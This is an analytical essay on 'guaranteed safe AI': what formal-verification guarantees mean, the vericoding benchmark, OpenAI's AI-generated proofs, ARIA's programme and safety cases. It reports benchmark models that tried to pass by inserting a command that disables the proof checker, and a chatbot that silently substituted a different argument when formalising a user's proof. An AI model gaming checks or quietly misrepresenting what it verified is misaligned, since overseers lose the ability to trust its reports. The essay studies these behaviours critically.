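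His objection does succeed against anyone who means "guaranteed" unconditionally. If it were certain that the system could do no harm, there would be nothing for the monitor to detect. The advocates recommend a monitor, which shows that they don't mean the word this way.

The monitor must also raise the alarm early enough for the backup to work. In Ammann's temperature example, the model allows anything below 50, so a monitor that checks only for violations of the model does nothing at 49.9 and raises the alarm at 50, when the proof no longer applies. That leaves the backup ten degrees in which to cool the equipment if it fails at 60, but the alarm comes too late if it fails at 50. A looser model is more likely to be sound, but conditions can get worse before they violate it and trigger the alarm.

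### When an estimate counts as a guarantee

Ammann's three grades are a reply to Dickson's charge that advocates promised failure rates of zero. The May 2024 definition already allowed all three, so she didn't invent them to rebut that charge.

This answer makes "guarantee" mean much less. Ammann writes that with a convergent method people "can't trust a given likelihood estimate", because the search may have missed a whole group of failures. The proof guarantees the result of a computation that people may never finish.

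Ordinary random testing has nearly the same property. Suppose a program has a finite list of possible inputs, and a tester is equally likely to pick any of them on each trial. If she continues forever, the share of trials that fail will converge to the share of inputs that cause failure. With a world model that describes how often each input occurs and a specification that defines failure, her method comes close to qualifying as the weakest grade of guarantee. A tool like Hypothesis could search for the failing inputs.

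That is awkward for the advocates, because their case starts from the claim that testing cannot provide rigorous guarantees. Their approach still differs from testing because the definition requires a written world model and specification, and testers often have neither. But at this grade the advantage comes from writing down the assumptions, not from proof. A safety authority that receives a certificate marked "guaranteed" would need to know the grade to tell whether anyone had established a limit on the risk.

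### The bet on a lock

Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware", meaning software that people announce but never deliver. He wanted to see a demonstration, even one that might make him lose his bet against a provably unpickable mechanical lock. Goldhaber, who holds the other side of that bet, agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet but called the charge unfair. He said that less than a year had passed since the joint paper, that ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests, and that no researcher he knew of had promised major projects for 2024. He added that several wanted to settle the concepts first and wait for better AI tools.

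The two men had agreed more terms than the stakes and deadlines, in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post of August 2024:

- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys.
- Anyone who tries to pick the lock can study the design beforehand, because keeping it secret would only show that attackers had not seen it.
- If the locks exist but nobody makes a credible attempt to pick them, each man gives half his stake to charity.
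- A member of the team that runs LessWrong decides any dispute.
- If somebody does pick the lock, Hatfield-Dodds wins.

The last term makes the bet a test of the unconditional claim. After a successful attack, the designer of a verified lock could correctly say that the proof was still sound and that the attacker had used a tool outside the model, but Goldhaber would still owe $1,000. Another commenter observed that defining "pick" is a large part of the verification problem, and suggested that an arbiter should judge whether the proof's definition was adequate, which no theorem could decide.

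The bet is still open. When Goldhaber put his chances below 10%, he said he was not conceding. At these odds he breaks even if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9%, ignoring a possible draw.

If he loses only because nobody has tried to build the lock, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. It would support Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about vaporware, but not his much stronger claim about over-approximations. Hatfield-Dodds had offered to discuss a bet that would count only if somebody registered an attempt, which would have been more informative.

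### "Guarantee doesn't evoke swiss cheese"

A supporter made the sharpest comment on the name. Safety engineers compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If three layers each miss one failure in ten independently, one failure in a thousand gets through all three, but if they all miss the same failures, one in ten gets through.

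Under Ammann's post, a commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI wrote that he saw the approach as a source of such layers. He said that if others agreed, the name was "a misnomer", because a guarantee "doesn't evoke swiss cheese at all". He also said he could mostly agree with Hatfield-Dodds's talk and still do this work.

The commenter was probably Dougherty, who had used the same comparison in *July 2024 Welcome Edition*, the first issue of his newsletter (Dougherty, 2024). He wrote there that he had spent years telling people that formal verification was not the answer to AI safety. He had opposed a plan to write human values into a specification and prove an AI correct. The new proposals attracted him because he thought they treated safety as a matter of degree. So at least one informed reader understood the paper this way within about two months of its publication.

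Ammann replied that the Swiss cheese description didn't match how she thought of the approach. This surprised the commenter, because she had just written that it would not cure every AI risk, and he considered anything short of a complete cure to be Swiss cheese. Someone else suggested that she saw AI safety methods as layered when taken together, but not this method by itself.

Ammann's view may rest on a real distinction between tests and proofs. Tests miss some failures, and nobody knows in advance which, while a sound proof misses none that the model and specification cover. The commenter himself thought that proofs about each component and the connections between them would confine the remaining errors to the model gap and the specification gap. But hazards can still get through either gap in the deployed system.

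Dougherty wrote in an October 2025 post that a single verified module may be solid "cheddar" while the security of the whole system remains Swiss cheese. He complained that earlier position papers had "caused problems by taking the opposite stance", and he rebranded his newsletter, whose original name Omohundro had suggested. He also reported an email from Omohundro, who said he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace layered defence.

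### A conditional definition under an unconditional name

Whether the claim was always conditional therefore depends on who made it. Dalrymple and colleagues made it conditional in May 2024 by including the world model in their definition. Ammann restated that definition in 2025 rather than retreating from it.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro stated conditions but also made physical claims without them, and Tegmark did so again in his talk that December. Ammann's reply defends the joint definition but does not address those claims.

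Omohundro gave a more modest account of proof in his reply to Hatfield-Dodds's talk. He wrote that formal verification does not suddenly make safety easy, but that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find its weaknesses. This makes proof close to a requirement for safety. But "guaranteed safe" requires that a system with a proof be safe, and that does not follow.

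The co-authors could use the word in good faith. Mathematicians routinely speak of a "convergence guarantee" or a "guaranteed bound", and their colleagues understand that the result depends on the theorem's assumptions. People outside the field know the word from shops, where a guarantee on a washing machine is a promise that it will work and that the maker will repair or replace it if it doesn't. The 2024 definition includes no such promise. If the bound on overheating is 1% and one subsystem in a hundred overheats, the guarantee has still been kept.

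A lay reader who hears that an AI system is "guaranteed safe" will probably conclude that it cannot hurt anybody, or at least that somebody has promised it won't. This is a judgement about ordinary English, not a survey finding, but the experts' reactions support it. Dickson studied the proposals at length and still believed that their advocates promised a failure rate of zero. Hatfield-Dodds was present when the co-authors drafted the definition, and he still argued as if a guarantee ought to make monitoring unnecessary. A reader who sees only the name is much less likely to infer the conditions it leaves out.

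## 2025 and 2026: verified code, safety cases and the guarantees now claimed

Tegmark again used the title "Provably Safe AI" for his talk of 30 November 2025, but he now wanted to prove software safe. He proposed that people not deploy their most powerful neural networks, and instead have the networks learn new algorithms and knowledge and write them out as programs with proofs. Tegmark said that if Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him for a program and verify it rather than send him up to steer.

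This is the 2023 paper's route to proof-carrying code, and it still depends on how much of a network's knowledge anyone can turn into a program. Tegmark conjectured that the share grows with intelligence, from nothing for cats to a modest part for people and much more for a system close to superintelligence. He offered no measurements, and the history of face recognition gives some reason for doubt. Programmers spent decades trying to write down how people recognise a face, but computers became good at it only after engineers trained neural networks on photographs.

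### What the success rates count

Tegmark calls his method "vericoding". A person writes a formal specification, and an AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. He gave success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored.

Nine existing language models received more than 2,000 specifications in each language. A model filled in the missing program and proof, a script looked for attempts to cheat, and the language's verifier checked the result. If the check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, with a usual limit of five attempts in total.

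One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers, each written as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the output to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value equals the sum of the two inputs. A proof that the program meets this specification holds for every pair of numbers, but it doesn't limit how long the program takes or how much memory it uses. It also doesn't cover what an eavesdropper could learn by timing the addition, which matters if the numbers are secret keys.

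| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The middle column shows Tegmark's figures. Counting this way is reasonable when a verifier can pick out the correct answers, because a user can run all nine models and keep whatever passes. But a listener would probably take 82% to be the success rate of one AI system.

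He said that success at a simpler task, in which the program already exists and the AI only has to prove it correct, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But the 68% came from one model in June 2024, and the 96% from all the models together. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%. Comparing single models, the failure rate fell from 32% to 11%, which is still fast progress. The latest of these results are from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

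Bursuc and colleagues also read a random sample of the experiment's successful answers and found that about 9% met specifications that were too weak. Another 15% met specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, mostly in Rust and Lean, the verifier had approved a correct proof of something other than what the task's writer intended. A specification that only requires a list in ascending order, for example, is too weak because a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

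Some models also tried to cheat, for example by inserting a command that switches off the proof checker. The script caught the tricks the team knew about. This supports Tegmark's view that people can use programs from an AI they don't trust, as long as the AI cannot alter the specification or the checker.

The 300-line checker he again mentioned suits a simple proof language such as MetaMath. Dafny relies on a large automatic solver, so anyone who accepts Dafny's verdict has to trust the solver too. Lean checks explicit proofs with a much smaller core program, but the models did worst in Lean.

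The tasks were also small. Most have solutions under 100 lines, whereas seL4 has about 10,000 lines of verified code. The models failed more often as their solutions grew longer. Tegmark said his group was already verifying a much larger program, Signal, which would be the first formally verified messaging app. A finished proof could rule out whole classes of faults in the app's code, but someone who had taken over the phone could still read the screen.

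Bursuc and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded on its first flight in 1996, as a failure that extensive testing did not prevent. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5, a number related to that speed grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it. Formal verification would have required a proof that the number always fits. The engineers could have proved this by assuming Ariane 4's flight path, and the rocket would still have exploded.

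### Theorem proving in 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 forecast of machine-found proofs, and the later one of PhD-level theorem proving by 2026, have both held up well.

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI later judged that at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct and that one it had been confident about was wrong.

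By the autumn OpenAI was claiming far more. On 8 September it said it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many come with proofs in Lean and that OpenAI says some of the others could contain faults.

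OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more.

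Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and worries mainly about those without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, because without them outsiders can't easily tell which kinds are beyond its ability.

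OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and included its warning with the release. Readers can also see which results a computer has checked.

De Millo and colleagues thought people had to read a proof before trusting its theorem. Lean removes that need, but people still have to read the proof to understand why the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports complaints that AI companies have flooded mathematics with almost impenetrable papers. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had put Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, on a firm mathematical footing. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until outsiders can check the proof, the announcement is weak evidence.

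### A checked theorem beside an unchecked argument

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes paper with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof and the written proof don't match. If they are right, readers can't conclude from the Lean version that a computer has checked the paper.

They show how this can happen with a small example. The polynomial

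p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. That factorisation is −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The chatbot quietly used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true and the computer has confirmed it, but the argument that the user wrote is still wrong.

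They found a similar mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. The paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version uses five, so at that step Lean has confirmed a weaker statement by a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

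This type of mismatch does less harm in verified software, because the user runs the code that the verifier checked and can ignore the explanation. The formal statement still has to mean what the user wants. Mathematicians have studied the official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem since 2000, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI system to be harmless.

A faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and Bastounis and colleagues also prove that this is in general harder than the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text. People can still examine one short specification and judge whether it matches what they meant, but they can't leave the whole task to a program and expect a guaranteed correct result.

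Even a perfect proof about a model may not describe the real world, and the theorem itself is an example. If it is correct, the equations allow the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid to grow without limit in a finite time. Real water cannot do this, because it consists of molecules and the equations treat it as continuous.

### ARIA turns to what AI produces

Faster progress in AI also changed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview of 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had been about to choose a team to develop the machine learning for his gatekeeper workflow, but he now thought that ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the same abilities and that he would probably have chosen no team. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the £18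 million to the mathematical toolkit.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for uses in physical settings and made cybersecurity the main application. The physical projects were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed developers might keep the most dangerous models from the public. ARIA says on its current page about Dalrymple's programme that events have falsified this hypothesis. The physical projects that had already begun, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will continue to their planned end.

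Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In May 2026 she published version 2.0 of Dalrymple's programme thesis. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so the programme would help society withstand AI-related threats instead. This largely abandons the 2024 plan's aim of getting rival developers to commit to the method together.

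ARIA's wording changed too. An older page about Dalrymple's programme wrote of "quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems". ARIA now promises "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety" for the code, control systems and models that AI produces. The new claim is narrower and more credible. A verified firewall written by an AI protects its users against the attacks that its specification covers, but the guarantee doesn't restrict what the AI does elsewhere.

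There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann notes that in an earlier American military programme, verified components including seL4 held up when expert teams attacked real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA's 2026 funding call offers money to teams that will attack the newly verified systems. Such attacks can find channels that the proof's model leaves out.

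### World models and specifications lag behind

The new thesis contains much less evidence of progress on models of the physical world. One group still aims to define a common language that can combine differential equations, random processes, electronic circuits and neural networks in a single model. Ammann compares the proposed language to the relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases. A common language would make world models easier to write and combine, but engineers would still have to find out whether a given model is accurate.

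For climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. This is a large concession, because two models of an epidemic can agree perfectly about how fast a disease spreads and both be wrong.

Ammann also writes that as proving becomes easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If an AI helping to draft the specification leaves something out, a proof checker will not catch the omission. She plans tools that would show people hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and she lists whether AI models will remain reliable among the programme's open questions.

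Another problem on her list is how an outsider can know that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question". Dickson raised this objection in 2024, and ARIA now treats it as a research problem.

Jie Zou, a research fellow at the University of York, takes a safety engineering perspective in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026). She uses "world model" to mean an AI system's learned picture of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what will happen next. She considers these models very good at prediction but says that designers rarely build them to provide the information a safety claim needs, such as its assumptions, its uncertainty and the limits within which it holds.

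An accurate predictive model can still mislead an engineer about the effects of a change. Suppose drivers slow down in fog, so the records show few serious crashes in fog. A model trained on those records may correctly predict that foggy days are fairly safe, but it would be dangerous to rely on that prediction for a self-driving car that keeps its normal speed in fog. Predicting what would happen then requires a model of causes, and Zou announced a proposal for such models in a later post. Dalrymple and colleagues had put causal models on their scale in 2024, and researchers were still proposing ways to build them two years later.

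### Safety cases

Engineers in Zou's field promise safety through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Zou describes the aim as "justified confidence" that the system will operate "acceptably safely within its intended context".

A safety case for the lift might begin with the claim that it is safe enough to carry passengers in a particular building. The proof about the controller would support the claim that the door never opens while the cabin is moving. An inspection report would support the claim that the brake holds, and test records would show how often the door sensor fails. A review by other engineers would support the claim that nobody has overlooked a serious danger.

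This arrangement gives the proof a specific role and makes people defend its premises. But the word "acceptably" can conceal a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, and the company that writes a safety case usually wants it approved. A long safety case may also hide a poorly supported claim on which everything else depends. Zou adds that the simulator, the monitor and the safety case may be based on different assumptions. For example, if a car's assumed braking rate is 6 metres per second squared in the simulator but 5 in the monitor, a manoeuvre may pass a simulator test even though the monitor would stop it.

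### Where the conditions appear

The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars still use the 2024 name and definition. In a request for 2026 funding on the website Manifund, the organisers restate the definition, promise "auditable guarantees" and ask for $10,000 to commit to a monthly talk. The series is small, with 15 to 25 people at a live session and about 260 subscribers. On the event page for Barrett's *When AI met AR*, the organisers describe the goal more briefly as AI with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees".

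Writers tend to state the condition when they have room to explain the method, and to leave it out of a slogan or a one-line goal:

| Source | What it promises | Relative to what | Is the condition next to the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's talk | "Provably safe code" | A specification that a person writes | Partly. He says the proof shows that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification may be wrong |
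| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Solutions to open problems, or progress on them | For the checked results, a formal statement and Lean's checker | Yes. OpenAI warns about the unchecked results |
| ARIA's current page | "Quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety" | A formal model and specification | No |
| Ammann's thesis for ARIA | Planning tools with checkable guarantees | "A formal model" | Yes |
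| Manifund request | "Auditable guarantees" | A world model and a safety specification | Yes |
| Seminar event pages | "High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" | Not stated | No |
| Zou | "Justified confidence" in acceptable safety | The intended context and the evidence | Yes. It is part of the promise |

Ammann writes that a theorem in her planned database will be guaranteed true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Dietterich had recommended the word "modulo".

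Singh, a speaker in the seminar series, makes a bolder claim about the AI itself. In *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, he says new verification methods can certify properties of large language models, including the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. Ammann had written in 2025 that formally specifying safety for natural language seemed intractable. The two positions are compatible if Singh's certificates cover a stated collection of conversations, since developers can define such a collection without defining harmless speech in general. In his summary, Singh promises "stronger generalization guarantees" than ordinary evaluation but doesn't specify which conversations they cover. If they cover only a stated collection, a malicious user can choose a conversation outside it, where the certificate would not apply.
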